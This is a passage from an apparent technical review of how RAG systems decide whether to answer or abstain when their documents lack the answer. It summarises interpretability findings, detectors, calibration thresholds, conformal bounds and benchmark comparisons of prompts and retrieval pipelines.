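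The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But it stayed positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models still leaned towards answering them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that evidence is missing, but that this information does not control their responses.

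To find where this happens, they used the fact that the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's parts:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Each *v_k* comes either from an attention head, which carries information between positions in the text, or from an MLP sublayer, which processes each position separately. The term *κ* collects what is left over. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to every part and proceeded as follows:

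1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They then pushed all the gates towards open. A part whose gate stayed closed counts as "abstention-promoting".
3. Starting again from the first step, they pushed all the gates towards closed. A part whose gate stayed open counts as "commitment-promoting", where commitment means giving an answer.

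The circuit consists of the parts that remained despite the pressure. It was small in every model, with a median of 5.2% of the parts. The parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. When a model abstained, its margin typically rose until about 80% of the way through the layers and then dropped sharply. On this account, a model confabulates when the late drop is too small to reverse the earlier rise.

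Nguyen and colleagues tested the account by amplifying the parts that promote abstention or commitment. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting parts by up to three reduced the share of unanswerable questions that were wrongly answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised over-abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts had the reverse effect. Extreme amplification of a commitment-promoting part could almost eliminate over-abstention, but no amount of amplifying the abstention-promoting parts eliminated unsupported answers.

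Removing the abstention-promoting parts made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the commitment-promoting parts, which changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The labels are therefore somewhat misleading, because the gating procedure sorts parts by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they promote answering or abstaining. The "commitment-promoting" parts seem to carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, so removing them leaves the model less able to tell them apart.

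The pattern recurred in all ten models, but the researchers had to locate a new circuit in each. They also repeated the procedure on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. On two new datasets, a small classifier trained on the circuits' contributions outperformed decisions based on the models' own margins by an average of 6.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that the contributions carry a general signal, but not that the same mechanism governs the largest commercial models. The method also captures only common ways of starting an abstention, so it can miss a reply that begins confidently and mentions a gap later.

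### Weighing the causes

The circuit explains how a model comes to answer, but not why its correction is weak or what would strengthen it. Of the proposed causes, the wording of instructions has the most direct experimental support. A stricter prompt made GPT-4o abstain more often in PolicyBench, and adding a single sentence had a larger effect in Mohammadi's pilot. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstention.

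Instructions probably also explain why two studies seem to disagree about the effect of retrieved text. In the study by Joren and colleagues, adding passages made models abstain less. In PolicyBench, adding them made GPT-4o abstain far more, but the basic prompt had let the model answer from memory when it had no context. Whether retrieval raises or lowers abstention therefore depends on what the model would have done without the retrieved text.

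Topical passages better explain which uncovered questions models answer wrongly. *Signed but Steerable* and DeclineCraft both found that systems easily reject off-topic passages but struggle with related ones that lack the answer. The experiment with the altered singer's name suggests a narrower cause, that the passage contains something that could pass for an answer. If a resident asks for the savings limit, for example, a page about heating grants may do little harm unless it also contains a sum of money. Search design matters for the same reason. After the gold passages were deleted, the exact-word search in *Rethinking Agentic RAG* cut wrong answers from 12.8% to 8.3%.

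Training is the most likely reason models differ so much under the same instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that tests that give no credit for abstaining teach models to guess. The best evidence for the role of training comes from *AbstentionBench*, which tracked one model through successive training stages. Abstention improved in most categories while the model learned from example responses and human preferences, then fell when it was trained on tasks that reward only a correct result.

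Rewards for guessing can't be the full explanation. For questions with missing context, the category closest to RAG, the sharpest fall came at the first stage, when the model was copying example responses and nothing rewarded a lucky guess. The researchers suspect that these examples seldom include questions with missing context, so the model has little chance to learn how to handle them. If they are right, adding such questions to the examples could help without changing the rewards. Muhamed and colleagues also found that preference training raised refusal accuracy in OLMo 2 at every size, by a factor of 3.4 at 7 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra's over-abstention suggests that developers can also push a model too far toward abstaining.

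## Detecting uncovered questions before answering

Because models don't abstain reliably, a developer can add a separate check that decides whether the system answers at all. Such a check works with any model, including commercial ones that the developer can't retrain. If it runs before the model writes anything, it also saves the cost of answers that users shouldn't receive. What it can detect depends on what it reads:

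| The check reads | What it can notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A passport question sent to a benefits assistant | Its verdict stays the same when the documents change |
| The question and the knowledge base | That no document is close to the question | A close document may still lack the answer |
| The question and the retrieved passages | That the passages omit the savings limit | It can't tell an uncovered question from a retrieval miss |

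A check that reads only the question has the least information to work with. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tested classifiers of this kind on picking the answerable example from a pair. They scored 0.61 to 0.69 on three datasets, where 0.5 is chance. Without the documents, they must have relied on wording that correlated with the label, which wouldn't help with real users.

A system can also run the check after drafting an answer. *SURE-RAG* labels each draft as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported, but by then the system has already used compute to generate it.

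### A detector fitted to the documents

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues designed a detector cheap enough to run on every question. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each document into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these embeddings vary most, and the software keeps the top 200.
3. The software narrows these down further. It keeps either the directions with the most variation or those that best separate example questions from inside and outside the subject.
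4. It projects each new question onto the chosen directions. If *e_q* is the question's embedding and the rows of *P_m* are the *m* directions, the result is $e'_q = e_q P_m^{\top}$.
5. A classifier compares the result with labelled training questions. The simplest version draws a ball around the new question and takes the majority label of the training questions inside it. If the ball is empty, the question counts as out-of-domain.

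The documents determine the directions, but the last step compares questions only with other questions. Suppose the council deletes the sentence that gives the savings limit for the heating grant. A question about the limit has the same embedding as before, and the directions hardly change, so the detector will almost certainly still accept the question even though the documents no longer answer it.

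The researchers compared 12 versions of the detector with four standard methods on four datasets. The out-of-domain questions came from other subject areas. Accuracy was above 0.9 in 50 of the 64 combinations of method and dataset.

On 201 hand-labelled messages that 4chan users had sent to the COVID-19 vaccine chatbot, accuracy ranged from 0.353 to 0.771. ODIN, a standard method that uses a classifier's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, scored lowest, although it had scored 0.966 on the clean vaccine data. Even the higher scores may reflect little ability to tell covered questions from uncovered ones. Three methods scored exactly 0.766, which is what a program that rejected everything would score if 154 of the 201 messages were uncovered. The published results don't include the number of uncovered messages, but the researchers report that most test questions fell outside the regions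 their simpler detectors had learned.

The choice of training questions also matters. A ball detector trained to separate vaccine questions from questions on other subjects was 98.5% accurate at that task, but it caught only 53% of a set of hostile questions written by GPT-4o. Some of the hostile questions were about vaccines, such as whether they install microchips.

For an end-to-end test, the researchers used 150 vaccine questions that GPT-4o had reworded and 150 messages from 4chan. Their best detector had learned from vaccine questions and GPT-4o's hostile ones. They compared it with GPT-4o itself, which received examples of both kinds in its prompt:

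| | Covered questions accepted | Out-of-domain questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector | 134 of 150 | 48 of 150 |
| GPT-4o | 126 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Ball detector | 73 of 150 | 98 of 150 |

The best detector made 182 correct decisions and GPT-4o made 215, while accepting every question would have produced 150. The detector was much faster, though, taking about 26 microseconds per question once the embedding was ready, compared with 3.2 seconds for GPT-4o.

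Some of the detector's 102 misses may not be mistakes. The 150 messages came from the full 4chan collection, which the researchers knew contained some answerable questions. A judge model also rated answers to the missed messages as more relevant than answers to those the detector caught (4.41 against 3.54 out of 5). The researchers take this as a sign that the detector's errors tend to result in useful answers, but wrong labels would produce the same pattern.

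The same test measured how much harm out-of-domain questions do when a system answers them. Human raters gave the answers a relevance score of 4.37, compared with 4.71 for covered questions. Correctness barely differed, at 4.38 and 4.43. That small gap offers limited reassurance, because the judge model's instructions covered only whether an answer met scientific and medical standards, not whether the documents supported it. A true answer from the generator's memory would therefore get full marks. The researchers had also told the generator never to refuse, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary system would do. In a second domain, substance use, the judge model rated GPT-4o's answers to out-of-domain questions lower on correctness than its answers to covered ones (4.41 against 4.84).

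### Testing how close a question is to the documents

Li and colleagues compare each question with the documents themselves. They start with questions the knowledge base is known to answer and measure how similar each is to its closest passages. The null hypothesis is that a new question comes from the same distribution as these known questions. If the new question is much further from the documents than the known ones are, the test rejects the hypothesis and flags the question as uncovered.

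For a new question *q*, let *t(q)* be a score that rises as the question gets further from the documents, such as the negative of its highest similarity to any passage. With *n* known questions, the p-value is

$$p(q) = 1 - \frac{1 + \#\{i : t(q_i) \le t(q)\}}{1+n}$$

Suppose the council has 99 known covered questions, and 97 of them are at least as close to the documents as the new one. Then *p* is 1 − 98/100, or 0.02, and a test at the 5% level flags the question.

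If the known questions are representative and numerous, the test wrongly flags about 5% of covered questions. If 950 out of 1,000 questions are covered, it would wrongly flag about 48 of them, almost as many as the 50 uncovered questions it is meant to catch. There is also no guarantee of how many of those 50 it will catch.

An organisation with no known questions can have a language model generate some from the documents, but then the 5% limit no longer holds. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5. The generated questions gave nearly the same threshold as real ones on biomedical abstracts from PubMed, and a stricter one on medical textbooks. Both thresholds detected questions on unrelated subjects well.

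The test is excellent at detecting questions on a different subject from the knowledge base. With either collection as the knowledge base, most versions of the score reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on general-knowledge questions. With PubMed abstracts as the knowledge base, they reached only 0.58 to 0.66 on the most similar questions, which came from the biomedical set BioASQ. The labels may explain part of this failure, because Li and colleagues labelled questions as uncovered based on their source dataset, and PubMed abstracts may well answer some of the BioASQ questions.

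MedCPT, an embedding model trained on biomedical searches, gave the system its best accuracy on the textbook questions, but it was the worst of six at detecting questions the knowledge base didn't cover.

### Why near misses get through

A passage can be very similar to a question because they share a topic, even if it doesn't contain the answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage separated answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when the comparison was with unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage.

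The same problem affects tables. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) pairs each table that answers a question with similar tables that don't, and finds that semantic search confuses the two. Modelling answerability explicitly helped find the right table, but training for it transferred poorly to new subject areas.

Li and colleagues' test should respond slightly when the savings limit is deleted, because the closest remaining passage will be a little further from the question. But if another page describes the savings limit for a different benefit, the change may be too small to detect.

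### Reading the retrieved passages

Detecting a near miss requires reading the passages. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* proposes a scorer called RINSE, which combines three measurements: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers a possible answer, and whether a small language model reading them together considers them sufficient. For a question *q* and passages *E*, the score is

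$$s(q,E) = \sum_{r} \frac{h_r(q,E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Each *h_r* is one of three measurements. The term *c_r* corrects for the number of passages, and *μ_r* and *σ_r* put the measurements on a common scale.

Across six datasets, RINSE ranked the sufficient evidence above the insufficient evidence in 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method and 78.4% for a frontier model asked the same question. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. On articles about invented news, where a model cannot rely on memory, RINSE scored 77.3%, while methods based on the model's draft answer scored close to chance. Its worst result was 68.4%, so it would still miss many cases of insufficient evidence.

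Joren and colleagues combine a sufficiency label with the model's confidence in a method called selective generation. They don't simply abstain whenever the context is insufficient, because models often answer correctly anyway. The method has four steps:

1. FLAMe, the smaller of their two labelling models, reads the retrieved text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the context sufficient if any piece is. (This could miss evidence that is spread over two pieces.)
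2. The model estimates its own chance of being right. Commercial models give their two most likely answers with a probability for each. Open models write 20 answers and then judge five times whether an answer is correct.
3. A logistic regression uses the label and the confidence to predict whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system withholds the answer if the prediction is on the wrong side of a threshold.

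If *s* is 1 for a sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the confidence, the regression has the form

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 p + \beta_2 s)}}$$

Varying the threshold gives a curve of accuracy against answer rate. On HotpotQA, adding the label raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy by more than 10% over confidence alone at the most accurate settings. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions.

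For Gemma on Musique, the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly. Joren and colleagues suggest that with so many errors, confidence alone was enough to predict most of them.

The method needs at least one draft answer, so it runs after the model writes an answer but before the user sees it. It also learns to predict whether an answer is correct, not whether the documents support it. It will therefore accept a confident, correct answer that comes from the model's training instead of the documents, which the council's assistant should withhold.

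### Thresholds on a different mix of questions

All these checks rely on a threshold chosen using example questions. On familiar data, changing the threshold has a predictable effect. In *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), raising it from 0.05 to 0.30 cut the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 27.1% to 21.0%, but also cut the answer rate from 84.0% to 74.3%. The same threshold can give very different results on a different mix of questions.

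In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures, each half SQuAD and half another dataset. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single probability threshold for answering therefore accepts too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions or rejects too many right answers to familiar ones.

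Their remedy was a second model, called a calibrator, which predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and on a third dataset that was unfamiliar to the first model but different from the one in the test. The table gives the largest share of questions each method could answer while staying 80% accurate:

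| Method | Answer rate at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% |

Most of the gain came from having a calibrator at all, and only 2.4 percentage points came from the unfamiliar data. The calibrator had almost no advantage when the test questions were all from SQuAD or all from elsewhere, which suggests that mixing the two causes the difficulty.

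This work assumes that the passage contains the answer, so confidence only has to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. That assumption fails when a question is uncovered. Kamath and colleagues tested this case on SQuAD 2.0 by treating low confidence as a sign that a question was unanswerable. Even with the best threshold, the calibrator scored 54.0, compared with 48.9 for always abstaining. They conclude that recognising unanswerable questions and abstaining under distribution shift are very different tasks, so a council can't assume that a check for one will work for the other.

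Newer studies also find that thresholds fitted on one dataset can fail on another. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a threshold for answering from memory fitted on TriviaQA let models answer too often on PopQA, another set of factual questions, while one fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA. The models still ranked their answers in the same order, and only the threshold was misplaced. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports a case on Natural Questions in which the ranking improved but the overall score was negative because the calibration came from another dataset.

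If only the threshold is wrong, a small set of labelled questions from the new setting may be enough to correct it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) supports this. Some of its detectors, which use a signal of unanswerability inside the model, transferred badly to new datasets until the researchers reset the threshold. Selective generation may need more than a new threshold, because the regression weights can also be wrong for a new dataset. Gemma's regression used the sufficiency label on HotpotQA but gave it no weight on Musique.

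Thresholds don't always fail when the data changes. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on LongFact kept errors fairly close to their targets on FactScore. Both datasets call for long factual answers, though, so the shift may have been mild.

A council could use a second test from Li and colleagues to detect a change in the questions it receives. The test compares a batch of questions with a group known to be covered. With 50 questions in each group, it flagged every batch in which 30% of the questions were about general knowledge. For medical exam questions close to the textbooks, it flagged every batch only when at least 60% of the questions were uncovered. A newly announced benefit that resembles an existing one could therefore generate many unanswerable questions before the test detected the change.

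### A guarantee for limited shift

Some methods offer a mathematical limit on errors. They run the system on a calibration set, measure how often it goes wrong and add a safety margin. The usual guarantee requires calibration and future questions to come from the same distribution. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that the share of correct claims could fall below the promised level when the calibration data came from a different distribution.

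Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, prove a bound that allows for some shift. It requires the Hellinger distance between the calibration distribution *D* and the real distribution *Q* to be at most *ρ*. This distance is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common:

$$H(D,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_z \sqrt{D(z)\,Q(z)}}$$

Let *R̂* be the average error on the calibration set and *V̂* its variance. With a large calibration set, the error on the new distribution is at most about

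$$\hat R + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-\hat R) + 2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\hat V}$$

A smaller calibration set adds further terms, and the guarantee holds with a probability chosen in advance, 90% in the experiments.

A single uncovered question can't satisfy or break this condition, because the bound concerns the average over a whole mix. What matters is how many uncovered questions arrive. Suppose the council calibrates on covered questions only, and its system gets 20% of them wrong. If a share *u* of real questions is uncovered and unlike anything in the calibration set, the distance works out to $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-u}}$. The last column assumes that the system gets every uncovered question wrong:

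| Uncovered share | Hellinger distance | Bound on the error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 33% | 22% |
| 8% | 0.20 | 48% | 26% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 68% | 36% |

The bound is loose because it covers every possible shift of that size. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, it stayed informative only up to a distance of 0.2, which in this example allows for about 8% uncovered questions. They created the shifts by giving different weights to existing examples, so no new kinds of question appeared. They also measured error by word overlap with a reference text, so a justified abstention would count as a failure unless the reference was also an abstention.

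A second theorem in *C-RAG*, that retrieval lowers the bound even under shift, excludes uncovered questions more directly. It applies to a one-layer transformer and requires the knowledge base to exceed a minimum size. That minimum grows as the rarest answer becomes rarer in the knowledge base, and no size is sufficient if an answer is missing altogether.

The council can make the first bound more useful by including uncovered questions in its calibration set. If they make up 10% of that set and 20% of real questions, and each kind of question otherwise stays the same, the distance is 0.10, compared with 0.32 when the set has none. The council would still have to label a sample of residents' questions by hand to estimate what share are uncovered.

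## Comparing prompts and retrieval pipelines

If a council's assistant answers too many questions that its knowledge base doesn't cover, the council can add a separate check, reword the prompt, or change the search. The last two don't require training a model. People can easily misjudge whether these changes help, because changing one part of a RAG system usually changes other things too.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

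Researchers can attribute a difference in results to the prompt or the pipeline only if they keep the model, documents, questions, coverage share and grader the same, since any of these can also change the result. Abstention varied widely between models using the same retriever in DeclineCraft, and one model's lead disappeared under a new judge model in Mohammadi's pilot.

The amount of retrieved text also matters when comparing pipelines. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) compares five open-source pipelines and gives them the same settings where their designs allow. Each splits documents into chunks of about 512 tokens, passes six chunks to the model and ignores earlier questions in the conversation. Without these limits, a pipeline could do better just by supplying more text.

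Sometimes researchers can't test both methods under the same conditions. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) compares models that read whole news articles with models that read retrieved chunks. The first group receives every article that contains the evidence, plus 20 others. For the second group, the retriever has to find the evidence among all 609 articles. The researchers note that this measures how much retrieval failures hurt performance and isn't a direct comparison of the two methods.

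A comparison also needs both covered and uncovered questions, because a faulty search can make a model abstain more often, which would earn a high score on a test with only uncovered questions. In *MuninAI* (2026), adding five retrieved abstracts to the prompt raised the abstention rate of Qwen3.6 from 22.6% to 74.9% and that of Qwen3.8 from 4.0% to 49.8%. The paper attributes the rise to searches that missed the relevant document.

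### Six kinds of unanswerable request

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2025), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe UAEval4RAG, software that writes unanswerable requests for any knowledge base. It produces six kinds:

| Kind | Example | Would a new document help? |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Is a pet allowed? | No, the user has to name the place |
| False presupposition | When did the first Disney resort in Georgia open? | No, there is no such resort |
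| Nonsensical | How do I turn purple into time? | No |
| Unsupported format | Asking a text-only system for a photo | No |
| Unsafe | How to disable the seat-belt chime in someone else's car | No, the system should still refuse |
| Out-of-database | How to create a social media account with an online tool, when the documents don't explain it | Yes |

Only the out-of-database requests test coverage. In the other five categories, the problem is in the request itself, and adding documents would not fix it. For example, the knowledge base may contain a dozen answers to "Is a pet allowed?", one for each campsite.

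For those five kinds, a language model receives a random passage, a definition and some examples. It writes a request and explains why the request fits the definition, and a second prompt checks the result. Out-of-database requests take more steps:

1. A model extracts key phrases from the knowledge base.
2. Software collects recent news articles about those phrases.
3. A model writes a question and answer from each article.
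4. The software retrieves the six chunks of the knowledge base most similar to the question, and a model tries to answer from them.
5. The software keeps the question if that attempt doesn't match the answer from the news.

The last step could keep a covered question if the evidence ranked seventh or the model misread it. Using recent news makes this less likely. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two datasets and judged that, on average, 92% fitted their definitions.

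UAEval4RAG's two main metrics are the unanswered ratio, which is the share of requests that a system declines, and the acceptable ratio, which is the share that receive the right kind of response for their category. If someone asks a text-only system to play a recording of the storming of the Bastille, the reply "I couldn't find a recording" counts as unanswered but not as acceptable, because the system should have explained that it can't handle audio.

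The acceptable ratio depends on a judge model, and three candidate judges agreed with human labels on 81% to 84% of 150 responses. The published criteria accept a plain refusal of an underspecified request, but an example in the judge's instructions contradicts this by marking "I don't know" as unacceptable. The unanswered ratio for one TriviaQA set-up is 29.2% in one of the paper's tables and 54.2% in another, so the acceptable ratio is safer for comparing pipelines.

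### Why no set-up was best everywhere

Peng, Choubey and colleagues tested 27 set-ups on both TriviaQA and MuSiQue, the multi-step question set. The set-ups combined three embedding models with different search methods, rerankers and ways of rewriting the question. (A reranker reorders the retrieved chunks by relevance before the model reads them.) GPT-4o wrote the answers. Each set-up faced 500 ordinary questions from the dataset and 600 unanswerable requests, 100 of each kind. The researchers ranked the set-ups with a joint score:

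$$\text{joint score} = 0.7 \times \text{correctness} + 0.3 \times \text{acceptable ratio}$$

None of the three best set-ups on TriviaQA was among the three best on MuSiQue. The researchers conclude that no set-up is best for every knowledge base, which they attribute to differences in how knowledge is distributed across the datasets.

The top-three lists are weak evidence for that. Random rankings of the 27 set-ups would produce two lists with nothing in common 69% of the time. The scores are also noisy. Keyword search doesn't use embeddings, so changing the embedding model shouldn't affect it. Yet three keyword set-ups that differed only in their embedding model had joint scores of 77.5, 76.7 and 76.0 on TriviaQA. The top three set-ups overall on that dataset were only 0.2 points apart.

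With the same reranker and no rewriting, keyword search and embedding search were both 86% to 88% accurate on TriviaQA. On MuSiQue, keyword search was only about 35% accurate, compared with 44% to 46% for embedding search, probably because a multi-step question doesn't name everything the system has to look up. For example, the question about the bus to the heating-grant office doesn't mention the ward or the address, so a search for its words will miss the pages that link them. HyDE, which searches with invented answers, raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 44.4% to 52.2% with OpenAI's embeddings, but by less than two points with the other two embedding models.

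One component had a consistent effect. Using GPT-4o as the reranker made GPT-4o's answers worse and its handling of unanswerable requests better in all six comparisons:

| Dataset and embedding model | Correct, no reranker | Correct, GPT-4o reranker | Acceptable, no reranker | Acceptable, GPT-4o reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, OpenAI | 88.4% | 77.6% | 49.0% | 54.3% |
| TriviaQA, BGE | 87.2% | 81.6% | 53.5% | 58.0% |
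| TriviaQA, Cohere | 88.0% | 83.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% |
| MuSiQue, OpenAI | 43.6% | 35.0% | 56.8% | 65.2% |
| MuSiQue, BGE | 44.2% | 39.0% | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| MuSiQue, Cohere | 46.6% | 38.6% | 63.3% | 63.8% |

A plausible explanation is that the reranker discarded useful passages along with useless ones, leaving the model with less to answer from. That would be the same false caution as in *MuninAI*.

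### Separating coverage from the other requests

Out-of-database requests are a sixth of the unanswerable set, so they determine only 5% of the joint score. A pipeline could get much worse at handling uncovered questions without moving much in the ranking. The test of three models, all now outdated, shows how much this matters:

| Dataset and model | Correct on ordinary questions | Acceptable, out-of-database | Acceptable, other five kinds |
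|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, GPT-4o | 84.8% | 81% | 46.8% |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 95% | 73.4% |
| TriviaQA, Gemini Pro | 74.8% | 77% | 45.8% |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 37.4% | 85% | 54.8% |
| MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.2% | 97% | 86.0% |
| MuSiQue, Gemini Pro | 15.6% | 79% | 57.4% |

On MuSiQue, Claude has a higher published joint score than GPT-4o (47.5 to 44.1). GPT-4o scores slightly higher (51.7 to 50.2) when out-of-database requests are the only unanswerable ones counted. Claude's lead came largely from other unanswerable requests, such as those for photos or unsafe advice, which may not matter to an organisation that wants to know how a system handles gaps in its documents.

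Out-of-database requests were also among the easiest for every model, perhaps partly because a question written from a news article is further from the documents than a question with one condition changed. Their difficulty varied little between knowledge bases. With one fixed system, the acceptable ratio for these requests was 83% on MuSiQue, 82% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 81% on HotpotQA, while the ratio for unsafe requests ranged from 38% to 63%.

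### How much a prompt can change

The same study compared three prompts. The default prompt supplies the context and question. The second gives an instruction for each kind of defect and tells the model to refuse if it doesn't have enough knowledge. The strict prompt allows the model to use only information from the context.

| | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, acceptable | MuSiQue, correct | MuSiQue, acceptable |
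|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.4% | 49.0% | 52.2% | 55.7% |
| Lists the defects | 87.2% | 84.7% | 38.2% | 90.2% |
| Strict | 74.8% | 82.3% | 18.0% | 87.8% |

These effects are far larger than those of any embedding model. But the second prompt nearly repeats the grading criteria, so some of its gain comes from telling the model how it will be graded. The published results don't break down the prompts' effects by category, so it is unclear how much of the gain relates to coverage.

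Peng, Choubey and colleagues describe the loss on answerable questions as slight, which is fair for the second prompt on TriviaQA but not for the strict prompt on MuSiQue. The strict prompt cut the share of MuSiQue questions answered from 76% to 25%, but raised the share of those answers that were right only from about 69% to 73%. It therefore removed right answers at almost the same rate as wrong ones. Some of the lost answers may have come from the model's memory, and a benefits office would want those removed.

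### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

A cleaner way to compare prompts is to ask the same questions with different evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* does this with 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Its author, Setiawan, ran three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters without any further training. Each question comes with five passages, in four versions:

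- Supporting: all five are gold passages. Most questions have only one or two, so they repeat.
- Degraded: three are gold and two are near misses.
- Missing: all five are near misses from the retriever.
- Misleading: one is a gold passage with the answer replaced by a false one, and four are near misses.

A model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the others. Setiawan could make believable replacements for only 202 Natural Questions items and 330 HotpotQA items, so the misleading version uses just those.

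He compared five policies. All tell the model to use only the context and to begin its response with "answer" or "abstain", so grading an abstention requires no judge model. The first policy adds nothing. The second adds an explicit instruction to abstain if the context lacks enough information, and the third asks the model to reason about this first. The last two use the second policy's prompt and then ask the question again without passages. One abstains if the model confidently remembers a different answer, and the other abstains if a separate model finds that any passage contradicts the remembered answer. The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over models and datasets:

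| Policy | Supporting | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Reasoning first | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Compare with remembered answer | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Check passages against remembered answer | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

When supporting evidence was missing, the instruction almost eliminated answers, with most of the measured benefit coming from one combination of model and dataset. Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the Natural Questions items without the instruction and 1.0% with it, while the rates for the other five combinations were already below 4% without the instruction. But when supporting evidence was present, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 46% of those answers had been correct.

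Misleading evidence remained a far bigger problem even with the instruction, and Llama 3.1 8B still answered 74.3% of the Natural Questions items. The instruction is to check whether the context contains enough information, and a passage with a false date for Mount Etna's last eruption meets that requirement. On HotpotQA, Llama answered only 27.9% of the items. Setiawan suggests that a false name there often breaks the link between two facts, which a model can detect without knowing the correct name.

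The two policies that use memory caught many more false passages, but the first also abstained on half of the questions that the models could answer correctly with supporting evidence. Both policies depend on the model already knowing the subject. Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions from memory, so comparing answers only lowered its rate of response to misleading passages from 13.6% to 13.0%. A council would probably see similarly little benefit for its local rules, which a model is unlikely to remember.

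A test with only missing evidence could not have separated the last four policies, which all answered less than 1% of the time. The models tested were small, however, and Setiawan does not claim that the results extend to the largest ones.

### Exact search and similarity search

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* compares two systems that use the same model but search differently. In both, Qwen3.5-Plus makes a plan, searches up to eight times and then answers. LogicalRAG lets the model require words, exclude words and look for exact phrases, then orders the matching passages with a standard keyword ranking. The other system takes a natural-language query and merges the results of a keyword search and an embedding search.

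The researchers removed the gold passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets. LogicalRAG abstained more often on all three:

| Dataset | Abstains, hybrid | Abstains, LogicalRAG | Confabulates, hybrid | Confabulates, LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.3% | 94.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 73.3% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| MuSiQue | 72.8% | 80.8% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
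| Average | 76.7% | 82.8% | 12.8% | 8.3% |

Across 1,200 questions, that is about 73 more abstentions, of which roughly 54 replaced a confabulation and 18 replaced a correct answer. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers' explanation is that the model can learn from a failed exact search. If no page contains both "heating grant" and "moves in with", a search for them returns an empty list. The model can then try "lives with" and "relative", and each empty list is further evidence that the council has no such rule. A similarity search doesn't provide this evidence because it always returns passages, often many of the same ones when the model rewords the query.

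Other results are consistent with this account but don't settle it. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), five of the 51 questions about a document had no answer in it. A system using embedding search answered four of these five, one using keyword ranking answered two, and one using exact string matching answered none. The exact-string system also never abstained on an answerable question. However, five unanswerable questions is a very small sample. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that models correctly refused 95% of the time when given random passages, but had trouble with near-miss passages, whether keyword ranking or embedding search had picked them. If that result holds, passages found by keywords aren't safer for a model to read, and any advantage of LogicalRAG must come from the search itself.

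The study doesn't report how often searches came back empty or whether abstentions followed them. The two systems also received different advice on how to search, which could affect when a model gives up. Several experiments would test the explanation:

- Let the similarity search return nothing. The retrieval tool in *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) already does this by dropping passages below a similarity threshold. If the explanation is right, adding such a threshold to the hybrid system should close much of the gap.
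- Fill LogicalRAG's empty lists with the closest passages. Its abstentions should then fall.
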